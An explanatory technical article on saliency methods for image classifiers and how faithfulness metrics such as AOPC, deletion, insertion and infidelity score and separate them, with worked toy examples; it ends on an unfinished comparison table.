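# How well evaluation metrics tell saliency methods apart, and how this depends on the input images

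## Saliency maps and what it means for a metric to tell them apart

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as goldfish or fire engine. A saliency map is an array of values for how much each pixel or region of the image mattered to one of those scores, usually shown as a heat map over the image. A saliency method is a procedure for producing such maps. Researchers have published many saliency methods that disagree with one another, so other work has introduced metrics that score the maps and rank the methods by those scores. Whether these metrics can tell the methods apart is less settled, and depends partly on which images the test uses.

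*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows the disagreement on a single photograph of a cat and a dog. The classifier, a convolutional network called VGG, has classes for both "tiger cat" and "boxer", so each method can produce a map for either. An older method, Guided Backpropagation, produces finely detailed maps that are nearly identical for the two classes. The paper's own method, Grad-CAM, produces coarser maps that mark only the cat's region for "tiger cat" and only the dog's for "boxer".

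Both methods use the same network and photograph, but they trace the score back to different layers. Guided Backpropagation goes through every layer to the individual pixels, dropping negative signals. Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, where VGG has reduced the picture to a grid of 14 by 14 cells, and then stretches that grid back to full size. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, which is too coarse to show a stripe. When Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the two maps together, the cat's stripes and pointed ears stood out and the dog disappeared.

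### Three families of methods

*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) sorts saliency methods into three families. Gradient-based methods send a signal backwards from the class score to the pixels. The simplest version, introduced by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), uses the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel. Class-activation methods combine the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, which are grids recording where in the picture the network detected each of its learned patterns. Perturbation-based methods alter the picture many times and record how the score changes. Zeiler and Fergus did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) by covering parts of the image. These methods don't require access to the inside of the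 network, but they can take thousands of runs per picture.

| Method | Family | How it arrives at a value |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradient-based | Takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradient-based | Averages the gradient over blends between a reference image (often black) and the photograph, then multiplies by the difference between the two |
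| SmoothGrad | Gradient-based | Averages the gradient over noisy copies of the photograph |
| DeepLIFT | Gradient-based | Sends back the difference between each neuron's activity on the photograph and on a reference image |
| DeepSHAP | Gradient-based | Averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference images, to approximate Shapley values |
| Grad-CAM | Class-activation | Weights each feature map by its average gradient, adds them up and keeps the positive part |
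| RISE | Perturbation-based | Hides random parts of the photograph and averages the masks, weighted by the class score each one leaves |
| LIME | Perturbation-based | Hides random superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) and fits a linear model to the scores |
| KernelSHAP | Perturbation-based | Works like LIME, with weights that make the linear model approximate Shapley values |

Shapley values come from the theory of cost sharing. A feature's Shapley value is how much adding it changes the model's output, averaged over every order in which the features can be added.

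The boundaries between the families are not entirely sharp. Strictly speaking, DeepLIFT does not use gradients, and *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) groups Grad-CAM with the backpropagation methods because it also needs a gradient. The grouping is still a good predictor of how a map looks. Gradient-based maps tend to be grainy, while Grad-CAM's are smooth and blurred.

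### Why there is no true map

When saliency methods disagree, we can't check their maps against the correct one because nobody has it. For some networks, it is doubtful that a single correct map exists.

Two toy functions from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, make the problem concrete. The first has one input:

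$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so the Gradient method gives *x* no credit. It is fair to call this a mistake, because *x* is the only thing that raised the output. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient from *x* = 0 to *x* = 2 and gives *x* the full credit of 1.

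Their other example is min(*x*₁, *x*₂), where the inputs go from a reference point of (0, 0) to (1, 3) and the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁, because *x*₁ is the smaller input along the whole path and so determines the output. Shapley values give each input half, because the minimum rises only when the second input is raised, and each input comes second in half of the orderings. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective". A real network contains a vast number of such interactions.

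Attempts to construct true maps have had little success. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tried using rule-generated images like those common in tests of human visual reasoning. They could obtain true maps only for very simple models, and the results did not resemble those from more complex models and datasets. Yang and Kim pasted known objects onto unrelated backgrounds, which gives a relative ground truth, but Gevaert and colleagues left that test out of their comparison because it works only with its own dataset.

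Outlines that people draw around objects can't serve as ground truth for saliency maps, because the classifier may have used something outside the object. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier relied partly on the road, a correct map marks the road, but this lowers its score against a box drawn around the car. They also show a photograph of sheep in which the network detected a cow. The RISE map for "cow" highlights the black sheep, which is useful because it exposes the error. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification*, argue more generally that overlap with the object measures the quality of the model as well as the explanation, so an accurate map of a poor model scores poorly.

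The opposite error is also possible. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) warn in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that in medical imaging, a heat map may closely match a lesion even though changes to the lesion barely affect the prediction.

The property at issue is faithfulness, which is how accurately a map reflects what the model relied on for a given image. Some papers, including Tomsett and colleagues', call it fidelity. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) distinguishes it from localization, the overlap between a map and the structures people have annotated. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also distinguishes it from plausibility and stability. A method can do well on one of these properties and badly on another.

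Mathematical requirements on the method do not guarantee faithfulness either. Integrated Gradients was designed to meet such requirements, and they rule out some bad behaviour. But Tomsett and colleagues point out that a map giving every pixel the same value meets several of the usual requirements, even though such a map is useless.

The remaining option is to test the map against the model's behaviour. A faithfulness metric alters parts of the image, runs the classifier again and compares the change in the score with the map. If the prediction depended on the pixels with the highest saliency values, removing them should make the score fall quickly. Metrics differ in what they remove, the order in which they remove it, and how they reduce the result to a number.

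This idea is sensible, but a photograph with parts removed is unlike anything in the training set, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues recognized this early and reported that they could think of no empirical test to distinguish bad results caused by the damaged image from those caused by a faulty model or a faulty saliency method. Most problems with faithfulness metrics stem from this difficulty.

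A saliency map may be meant to explain why the network answered "tiger cat", or why it answered "tiger cat" rather than "boxer", and the pixels it should highlight may differ between the two. According to *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), most metrics assume the first question and do not address the comparison between classes.

### Discriminative power

A metric has discriminative power if it can separate saliency methods from each other and from uninformative maps. It has this power with a given set of images, so the same formula may do well on one collection of photographs and badly on another. Four questions make the idea precise:

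1. Does the metric separate real maps from uninformative ones?
2. Does it separate real methods from each other?
3. Does it do so on single images, or only on average?
4. Does the result hold for a new set of images?

An uninformative map is made without using the model. Stassin and colleagues used three: random values, the output of a Sobel filter (a standard edge detector), and a fixed bright blob in the middle of the image. The Sobel output is the most instructive because it looks much like many real saliency maps but depends only on the image. If a metric cannot rank a real method above such maps, it provides no evidence that the method reveals anything about the model.

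The breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues shows how a metric can pass this test and still leave the choice between methods open. Their classifier was a vision transformer, a network that handles a picture as a grid of patches. They removed patches in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence, so that lower is better. When they painted the removed patches black, a random map scored 0.355 and the real methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, which is hardly a difference at all. They then blocked the patches inside the network's own computation instead of painting over them. The random map now scored 0.512, while Grad-CAM and a method called Gradient Attention Rollout scored 0.336 each. That separates both methods clearly from chance and does nothing to separate them from each other. (The model was right on only 57% of its 116 test scans, and this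 is one dataset, so the figures serve better as an illustration than as a verdict on the methods.)

A tie like this may mean that the two methods are equally faithful, or that the metric cannot detect the difference between them. Poolpol and colleagues note that the two methods produced visibly different maps on scans without a lesion, so the tie does not mean that the maps agree. A metric's formula can make some differences undetectable. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, observe that two of the most popular metrics, deletion and insertion, use only the order of the values in a map. Two maps that rank the pixels identically therefore get identical scores, however different they look.

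### One method or one explanation

Published comparisons mostly report a metric's mean score over many images, which measures the method as a whole. This helps a developer choose a method for a product, but a radiologist looking at one scan needs to know whether the map for that scan is faithful. Tomsett and colleagues criticise metrics for assessing methods when people who act on individual predictions need an assessment of individual explanations.

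A method can have a better mean score than another and still do worse on most images. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.10 on 40 out of 100 images and loses by 0.02 on the other 60. Method A's mean is then better by 0.028. Gevaert and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the share of images on which one method beats the other, here called the win rate.

A method's mean score can be precise even when its scores vary widely between images. Tomsett and colleagues scored 10,000 small photographs, which made the uncertainty about each method's mean very small, but the scores of individual images were still widely spread. Gomez and Mouchère found the same spread with 100 images and decided not to mark any method's mean as the best in their tables. Some metrics, by design, cannot judge a single explanation. One that Gomez and Mouchère describe records only whether the model's confidence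 rose after masking each image, so it is informative only when averaged over many images.

Gevaert and colleagues compared DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT, the method it builds on, which takes less computation. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, DeepSHAP scored better on 60 to 80% of images by most metrics. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, DeepLIFT scored better on the majority of images by almost all metrics. The classifiers also differed, with a small network for the digits and a much deeper one for the photographs, so the images alone may not explain the reversal. Whichever was responsible, the best method in someone else's benchmark may not be the best for a different dataset and classifier.

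### Reliability and validity

Tomsett and colleagues borrow the terms "reliability" and "validity" from psychological testing. A metric is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. They compare each image to an examiner who marks the same set of saliency methods. The more closely the resulting rankings agree across images, the more reliable the metric is. A statistic called Krippendorff's alpha measures this agreement.

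Reliability is easier to establish than validity because it requires no true maps, but it is also the weaker property. A metric that ranked methods alphabetically would give the same ranking on every image and measure nothing. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) describes the resulting regress, in which methods explain models, metrics evaluate the methods, and researchers now have to check the metrics. Without true maps, researchers cannot check validity directly at any of these levels and must rely on indirect evidence, such as how a metric scores an edge detector.

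Tomsett and colleagues also hold that a valid metric must be reliable, so that inconsistent rankings count against it. This assumes that the methods' true order of merit stays the same from image to image. Grad-CAM's coarse grid might suit a photograph filled by one large animal but fail on a picture of a small bird among branches, and an accurate metric should then rank the methods differently on the two images. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that images differ in difficulty, and that model, method and metric are too tightly coupled for the source of an inconsistency to be easily identified. Rankings that shift between images therefore don't prove the metric wrong, but whatever the cause, they make the average ranking a poor guide to which method will do best on the next image.

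## How the metrics turn a map into a score

A small invented example shows how the faithfulness metrics work and where they differ. Suppose an image has three regions, a, b and c, and the model scores its chosen class as follows:

| Regions removed | Model's score |
|---|---|
| none | 1.0 |
| a | 0.4 |
| b | 0.8 |
| c | 1.0 |
| a and b | 0.1 |
| a and c | 0.4 |
| b and c | 0.8 |
| a, b and c | 0 |

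Region a matters most and b matters less. Region c makes a difference only once a and b are both gone.

Three saliency maps of this image assign different values to regions a, b and c. The graded map gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The peaked map gives them 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, which keeps the same order but puts nearly all the saliency on a. The reversed map gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

With real photographs, two papers can report a metric under the same name but compute different quantities, because researchers must first choose how to combine colour channels and which model output to use as the score. A colour pixel has three channels, so a method may produce three values for it. Gevaert and colleagues averaged the three, while Tomsett and colleagues kept the largest magnitude for their gradient maps. For the score, Tomsett and colleagues used the probability of the top class, and Gevaert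 and colleagues used the logit, the network's raw output before it is converted into a probability.

### Area over the perturbation curve

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, proposed one of the earliest metrics, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). The steps are:

1. Sort the regions by their values in the map.
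2. Replace the region with the highest value and run the classifier on the result.
3. Replace the next region as well, keep the earlier replacements in place, and run the classifier again.
4. After *L* steps, average the drops in the score.

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle$$

Here *f* is the model's score, $x^{(0)}$ is the original image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after *k* replacements, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. This removal order is called most-relevant-first (MoRF), and a larger AOPC is better.

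The graded and peaked maps both lead to removing a, then b, then c. The score falls from 1.0 to 0.4, 0.1 and 0, so the drops from the starting score are 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, and the AOPC is 2.5/4 = 0.625 for both maps. With the reversed map, the score stays at 1.0 after the first removal, then falls to 0.8 and 0, so the AOPC is 1.2/4 = 0.30.

The same formula also works when pixels are removed in the opposite order, least relevant first (LeRF). With a good map, the score should then stay almost unchanged for as long as possible, so a smaller AOPC is better. The graded and peaked maps get 0.30 and the reversed map gets 0.625. LeRF tests the low end of the map, which differs between methods. Some methods produce only positive values, while others also give negative values to pixels that count against the class. Removing those pixels first can raise the score and make the LeRF AOPC negative.

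For photographs, Samek and colleagues divided the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and filled each removed square with random colours. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they were interested in the highly relevant regions, so their score doesn't test how a map ranks the rest. The random colours are the only source of randomness, and they repeated the whole process ten times to reduce its effect. A constant replacement colour would remove the randomness, though the choice of replacement can also change the result. The procedure was slow. Two configurations with 5,040 images each took about 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores.

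### Deletion and insertion

Deletion, from Petsiuk and colleagues, uses the same removal process and reports the area under the curve instead of the area over it. The algorithm sets the next *N* pixels to zero, records the probability of the class, and continues until the whole image is blank. If $c_k$ is the score after step *k* and $p_k$ is the share of the image removed by then, the area is approximately

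$$\mathrm{DAUC} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{c_{k-1}+c_k}{2}\,\big(p_k-p_{k-1}\big)$$

and lower is better. (DAUC, for deletion area under curve, is the name that Gomez and colleagues use. They also divide all the scores by the highest one before computing the area.) In the example, the graded and peaked maps get 0.333 and the reversed map gets 0.767. If AOPC and deletion both run until the image is blank, with the same steps and the same replacement, they rank the maps for an image identically, because every curve then starts and ends at the same two scores.

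In the text of *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, Gomez and Mouchère (2023) incorrectly state that DAUC masks the least salient regions first. Their formula for deletion-style masking and the original definition both start with the most salient regions. Anyone who implemented the metric from that description and still preferred low scores would reward the worst maps.

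Insertion does the reverse, starting from a blurred copy of the image and restoring the sharp pixels in order from the highest value down. The score is the area under the rising curve (IAUC), and higher is better. Petsiuk and colleagues started from a blurred image rather than a plain canvas because sharp-edged shapes on a plain canvas can themselves fool the classifier.

Suppose we use a plain canvas in the example anyway. Adding a, then b, then c takes the score from 0 to 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0, and the area is 0.767. This equals the deletion area of the reversed map, because removing c, b and a from the full picture produces the same images in the opposite order. Gevaert and colleagues point out that most-relevant-first insertion equals least-relevant-first deletion if the procedure uses every pixel. Insertion provides separate information only if it starts from something other than deletion's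 blank image or stops early.

According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most studies run through all the pixels, but others stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%. Gevaert and colleagues stop at 15%. The first steps have most of the influence on the result in any case, as *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) notes, so both metrics mainly test the pixels that the map ranks highest.

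Which method scores better can depend on how many pixels are removed. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) removed pixels one at a time from an image of a handwritten zero, following maps from Integrated Gradients and Occlusion-1. Occlusion-1 blanks each pixel separately and records how much the output drops. The output changed faster with the Occlusion-1 order at first, but Integrated Gradients was ahead after about 20 pixels. They attribute this to Occlusion-1 describing each pixel in isolation, while Integrated Gradients better captures the combined effect of many pixels.

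Some researchers prefer deletion to insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion starts from the real image and so tests the model close to it, while insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from it. It also argues that insertion favours spread-out maps, because they add more of the secondary evidence early. *Look at the Variance!* makes a similar case. Both papers introduce their own saliency methods, and both found RISE strong on insertion, where it beat the methods introduced in *Look at the Variance!* by a wide margin. These results don't refute the argument about distance, which seems sound for the first steps. But deletion ends at a blank image, so its advantage shrinks as more pixels are removed.

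Neither metric involves chance once the map is fixed and the replacement is constant, but the map itself may vary. RISE uses random masks, so Petsiuk and colleagues ran it three times. With the VGG16 network, its deletion score was 0.0980 with a standard deviation of 0.0025. LIME scored 0.1014, a gap not much larger than that deviation. Ties also introduce arbitrariness. LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same value, so the order in which those pixels are removed depends on how the program sorts equal numbers.

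### What the order leaves out

AOPC, deletion and insertion use only the order of a map's values, so each gives the graded and peaked maps the same score for any image and any model. Using more images or a better replacement colour cannot separate two maps whose values have the same order.

Gomez and colleagues demonstrated this with a map from Score-CAM, a class-activation method. They multiplied all the map's values by a coefficient and applied the softmax function, which exaggerates differences between large and small values without changing their order. Raising the coefficient changed the map's appearance greatly, but its deletion and insertion scores stayed exactly the same.

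Whether this is a defect depends on what the map is for. Someone who only wants to know where to look first needs only the order. But the colours of a heat map show the values, and the peaked map shows a as 15 times as important as b. Removing a lowers the score by 0.6 and removing b lowers it by 0.2, so a factor of 3 would be more accurate. An order-based metric does not penalise this exaggeration.

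Gomez and colleagues proposed three additional measures. The simplest, Sparsity, describes how concentrated a map is:

$$\mathrm{Sparsity} = \frac{S_{\max}}{S_{\mathrm{mean}}}$$

Gomez and colleagues first rescale the map so that its values run from 0 to 1. The graded map then becomes (1, 0.4, 0) and has a sparsity of 2.14, while the peaked map has 2.93. This difference doesn't show which map is more faithful, because the formula doesn't use the model. An edge detector's output or a single bright dot could also have a high sparsity. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the measure ignores the class score and intend it to complement the other metrics. They suggest that a concentrated map may be easier for people to understand, but had not tested this with users.

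Their other two metrics, Deletion Correlation (DC) and Insertion Correlation (IC), are meant to measure calibration. By their definition, a map is perfectly calibrated if the ratio between any two of its values equals the ratio between the effects of the two corresponding regions on the class score. DC and IC belong to a wider group of metrics that use correlation.

### Correlating the values with the changes in score

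The simplest member of this group is single-pixel correlation, which Tomsett and colleagues take from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. It alters one pixel at a time, restores it before altering the next, and records each change $\Delta_i = f(x) - f(x_i)$, where $x_i$ is the image with only pixel *i* altered. The metric is the Pearson correlation between these changes and the map's values $R_i$, averaged over all images:

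$$F = \big\langle \rho(R, \Delta) \big\rangle$$

A Pearson correlation is 1 if two lists of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in proportion as the other rises.

In the example, removing a, b and c individually produces changes of 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The correlation is 0.997 for the graded map, 0.951 for the peaked map and −0.954 for the reversed one. The metric separates the two maps that AOPC could not because it uses all the map's values, both high and low.

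Its weakness is that it never removes two regions together. Region c gets a change of zero, although it can raise the score from 0 to 0.1 when it is the only region left. If a photograph contains two copies of the same evidence, removing either copy may change nothing, and the metric would then reward a map that marks neither. It also needs many runs of the classifier, 50,176 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Even with images of 32 by 32 pixels, Tomsett and colleagues altered only 100 pixels. They used the same pixels for every image but chose them at random, which introduces randomness into the metric.

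Ancona and colleagues dealt with joint effects through a property they named Sensitivity-n. A map has this property if, for every set of *n* pixels, the values of the pixels in the set add up to the change in the score when all of them are removed:

$$\sum_{i \in S} R_i = f(x) - f(x_S) \quad \text{for every set } S \text{ of } n \text{ pixels}$$

No map can satisfy this for every *n* unless the model behaves linearly on that image, because one number per region can't describe how regions interact. In the three-region example, the map for *n* = 1 must be (0.6, 0.2, 0), the individual drops, which add up to 0.8. But for *n* = 3 the values must add up to 1.0, because removing all three regions takes the score from 1.0 to 0.

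Since exact agreement is impossible, Ancona and colleagues measured how well the two sides of the equation correlate. For each value of *n*, from one pixel up to about 80% of the image, they drew 100 random sets of *n* pixels, computed the Pearson correlation over those sets, and averaged it over about a thousand images from each dataset. In the example with *n* = 2, the graded map scores 0.999 and the peaked map 0.913.

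The choice of *n* matters in the same way as the stopping point of a deletion curve, so a single Sensitivity-n figure is hard to interpret without knowing *n*. Occlusion-1 has a perfect correlation at *n* = 1 by construction, since its values are the drops in output from removing each pixel alone. Its correlation fell steadily as *n* grew in all their experiments, and they recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or a related method for studying the combined effect of many pixels.

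The random sets also cover only a very small fraction of the possible sets of pixels. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains more than a billion different pairs of pixels, and far more sets of larger sizes. Gevaert and colleagues warn that 100 sets become a worse approximation as images get bigger, and propose removing random groups of segments instead.

DC and IC combine the correlation with the cumulative removal of a deletion curve. DC removes the regions in order from the highest value down, without restoring them, and correlates each region's value $s_k$ with the drop at the step that removed it. IC does the same with the rises as the regions return to a blurred image:

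$$\mathrm{DC} = \rho\big(s_k,\; c_{k-1} - c_k\big) \qquad \mathrm{IC} = \rho\big(s_k,\; c_k - c_{k-1}\big)$$

(The formulas that Gomez and colleagues print are one step out, so that each region's value would go with the change caused by the next region.)

The graded map has a DC of 1 because removing a, b and c in turn lowers the score by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which are exactly the map's values. The peaked map has a DC of 0.926. However, a DC of 1 does not quite prove calibration, which is defined in terms of ratios. Adding 0.1 to every value in the graded map would change the ratio of a to b from 2 to 1.75 but leave the DC at 1.

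When Gomez and colleagues applied six saliency methods to a network that classifies photographs of birds, the results depended strongly on whether the metric used the saliency values. RISE had the highest DC, at 0.57 compared with 0.36 for the next method, but it ranked fourth on deletion. All six methods scored between −0.12 and −0.04 on IC, which they interpreted as no better than random values. They did not conclude that the methods are bad, because none was designed to be calibrated. They also noted that DC and IC, like deletion and insertion, may be less trustworthy because they use damaged images.

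Gomez and Mouchère later added versions of DC and IC that alter one patch at a time and restore it before moving on. For DC, this is single-pixel correlation with patches in place of pixels. They explain that deletion has no such version. If each region is restored before the next is removed, the map changes only the order of the example's scores, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, so their average is the same for every map.

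### Infidelity

In deletion, the map decides which altered images the classifier receives. In infidelity, the altered images do not depend on the map at all, and the map's values serve as a prediction of how the score will change. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the map's role in this way. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the metric as the average squared error of that prediction:

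$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\big(I^{\top}R - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\right]$$

*I* is a random alteration that the tester subtracts from the image *x*. The product $I^{\top}R$ is the sum, over all pixels, of the alteration times the map's value at that pixel. Lower scores are better.

In the example, let *I* be 1 for the removed region and 0 for the others, with one region removed at a time and each equally likely to be chosen. The graded map predicts drops of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the true drops are 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The squared errors are 0, 0.01 and 0.01, which average 0.0067. The average is 0.0371 for the peaked map and 0.2067 for the reversed map.

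Unlike a correlation, a squared error depends on the scale of the map. If we multiplied the graded map by ten, its infidelity would rise from 0.0067 to 12.67, although the map would look the same after normalisation. Gevaert and colleagues therefore include a scaling factor, which multiplies each map by whatever constant makes its predictions fit best:

$$\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[I^{\top}R\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(I^{\top}R)^2\right]}$$

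With this factor, the graded map gets 0.0055 and the peaked map 0.0087. Most of the gap between them without it came from scale. Whether a study includes the factor can therefore change how far apart two methods appear.

Saliency maps also differ in what their values mean. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with someone who puts $100,000 into one investment that returns 1.05 times the stake and $1,000 into another that returns 10 times the stake. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment matters more for deciding where to put the next dollar. But the first contributed more to the final capital, $105,000 compared with $10,000. Similarly, a gradient map measures the effect of a small change to each pixel, and has to be multiplied by the input before its values can predict the effect of removing a pixel. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing these two kinds of map separately.

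Infidelity alters the image at random, and Yeh and colleagues use two main kinds of alteration. The noisy baseline replaces the whole image with a reference picture plus random noise. Square removal removes a randomly placed square instead of scattered pixels, because they reason that removing scattered pixels loses little information when the neighbouring pixels remain. They estimate the average over these alterations by sampling, and Gevaert and colleagues use 1,000 samples per image.

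The choice of alteration partly determines which method ranks best. Yeh and colleagues proved that several well-known methods are each the best possible method for some kind of alteration. For tiny changes to single pixels, the best map is the gradient. For blanking single pixels, it is the Occlusion-1 map, adjusted for the input, and for pixel sets chosen at random in a certain way, it is the Shapley values. They also derived new maps by minimising infidelity directly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the map fitted to square removal had an infidelity of 2.27 when tested with square removal, compared with 5.78 for KernelSHAP and about 14 to 16 for the gradient-based methods. Yeh and colleagues say that this win was to be expected.

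They also tested infidelity against human judgement. They trained two classifiers on images with a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied only on the picture and the other only on the caption. Sixteen people looked at the explanations and said which half the model had used. They were right 88% of the time with the map that minimised infidelity, and between 47% and 53% of the time with the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, where guessing would give 50%. Only the map fitted to the metric helped, and it was fitted by removing either the left or the right half of the image, which were the two possible answers. The experiment supports infidelity for cases where the tester already knows which parts of the image to compare, which is seldom true of an ordinary photograph.

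### Average Drop

Average Drop, which Chattopadhay and colleagues proposed with the saliency method Grad-CAM++, needs only one altered image. It rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, enlarges it to the size of the photograph, and multiplies the photograph by it, so that pixels with low values go dark. The metric is the average loss of confidence:

$$\mathrm{AD} = \big\langle f(x) - f(M \odot x) \big\rangle, \qquad M = \frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}$$

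A lower score is better, because a good map should keep the parts of the image the model needs for its prediction. The metric uses the map's values as brightness levels and mostly tests whether the areas with high values are enough for that prediction. It involves no randomness.

This metric tends to reward maps that keep much of the image. The peaked map rescales to (1, 0.02, 0), which leaves little more than region a, so the score falls to about 0.8 and the drop is about 0.2. A cruder map of (0.5, 0.5, 0) rescales to (1, 1, 0) and removes only c. Its drop is 0, the best possible result, even though it treats a and b as equally important.

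Jung and Oh's variant, Average Drop in Deletion, reverses the mask to darken the high-value pixels, so a larger drop is better. This does not fix the problem, because the crude map still scores better than the peaked map. The crude map leaves only c and has a drop of 0.9, while the peaked map has a drop of about 0.6.

### The metrics side by side

The table shows each metric's result for the three maps. Here, insertion and IC start from a plain canvas, and infidelity removes one region at a time without the scaling factor.

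| Metric | Uses | Part of the map tested | Source of randomness | Graded | Peaked | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most-relevant-first (higher is better) | Order | High end | Replacement colours, if random | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.30 |
| AOPC, least-relevant-first (lower is better) | Order | Low end | Replacement colours, if random | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.625 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | Order | Mainly high end | None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.767 |
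| Insertion (higher is better) | Order | Mainly high end | None | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.333 |
| Single-pixel correlation (higher is better) | Values | Whole map | Choice of pixels | 0.997 | 0.951 | −0.954 |
| Sensitivity-n, *n* = 2 (higher is better) | Values | Whole map | Choice of pixel sets | 0.999 | 0.913 | −0.981 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | Values | Whole map | Choice of alterations | 0.0067 | 0.0371 | 0.2067 |
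| DC (higher is better) | Both | Whole map | None | 1.000 | 0.926 | −0.923 |
| IC (higher is better) | Both | Whole map | None | 0.986 | 0.975 | −0.974 |

All nine metrics rank the reversed map last, and every metric that uses the values scores the graded map higher than the peaked one. The example has only three regions and a model without noise, and real comparisons rarely give such clear results.

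### Other metrics in published comparisons

Gevaert and colleagues include several other metrics. They introduced Minimal Subset, which counts how many pixels must be removed, in the map's order, before the predicted class changes. They designed it because deletion tracks only the original class's score, and a removal that barely lowers that score may still raise another class above it. IROF, by Rieger and Hansen, is deletion with superpixels instead of pixels, so it favours maps that find the right regions over maps that find a few influential pixels. Both metrics use only the order in which the map ranks the pixels or superpixels.

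Impact Coverage works differently. The tester pastes an adversarial patch onto the photograph, which is a small image designed to make the classifier give a wrong answer. If the patch succeeds, its location is where the map's highest values should be. With *P* for the pixels under the patch and *T* for the same number of top-valued pixels in the map, the score is

$$\mathrm{COV} = \frac{|T \cap P|}{|T \cup P|}$$

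and 1 means that they coincide. This comes close to having a true map, but only for images that someone has attacked.

Max-Sensitivity, from Yeh and colleagues, often appears in the same tables, although it does not measure faithfulness. It measures the largest change in the map under very small changes to the image, so a method that returned the same map for every image would get a perfect score. ROAR retrains the classifier on images with their most salient pixels removed, so it can score a method but not an individual map.

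## How agreement between images is measured

When researchers compare saliency methods on a set of images, each metric produces a table of scores with a row for each image and a column for each method. To find out whether the ranking of the methods changes from image to image, we first have to separate the reasons the scores differ.

### What a single score consists of

Let $s_{mi}$ be the score of method *m* on image *i*. We can write it as a sum of five parts:

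$$s_{mi} = \mu + a_m + b_i + g_{mi} + \varepsilon_{mi}$$

- $\mu$ is the mean of the whole table.
- $a_m$ is the method effect, which is how far method *m* lies above or below that mean over all images.
- $b_i$ is the image effect, which is how far all the methods together score above or below the mean on image *i*.
- $g_{mi}$ is the interaction, which is what method *m* gains or loses on image *i* in particular.
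- $\varepsilon_{mi}$ is noise, which changes if someone runs the same test again.

The image effect can be large. If the model gives its class a probability of 0.99 on one photograph and 0.40 on another, the probability has further to fall on the first, so every method tends to get a higher AOPC there. But the image effect cancels when we compare two methods on the same image:

$$s_{Ai} - s_{Bi} = (a_A - a_B) + (g_{Ai} - g_{Bi}) + (\varepsilon_{Ai} - \varepsilon_{Bi})$$

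This is why Gevaert and colleagues recommend a paired test, which uses the difference between two methods' scores on each image. If the methods were tested on separate sets of images, differences between the images would also affect the comparison.

The interaction does not cancel, and it can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, higher scores are better:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
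| Method A, no interaction | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Method B, no interaction | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Method A, with interaction | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Method B, with interaction | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

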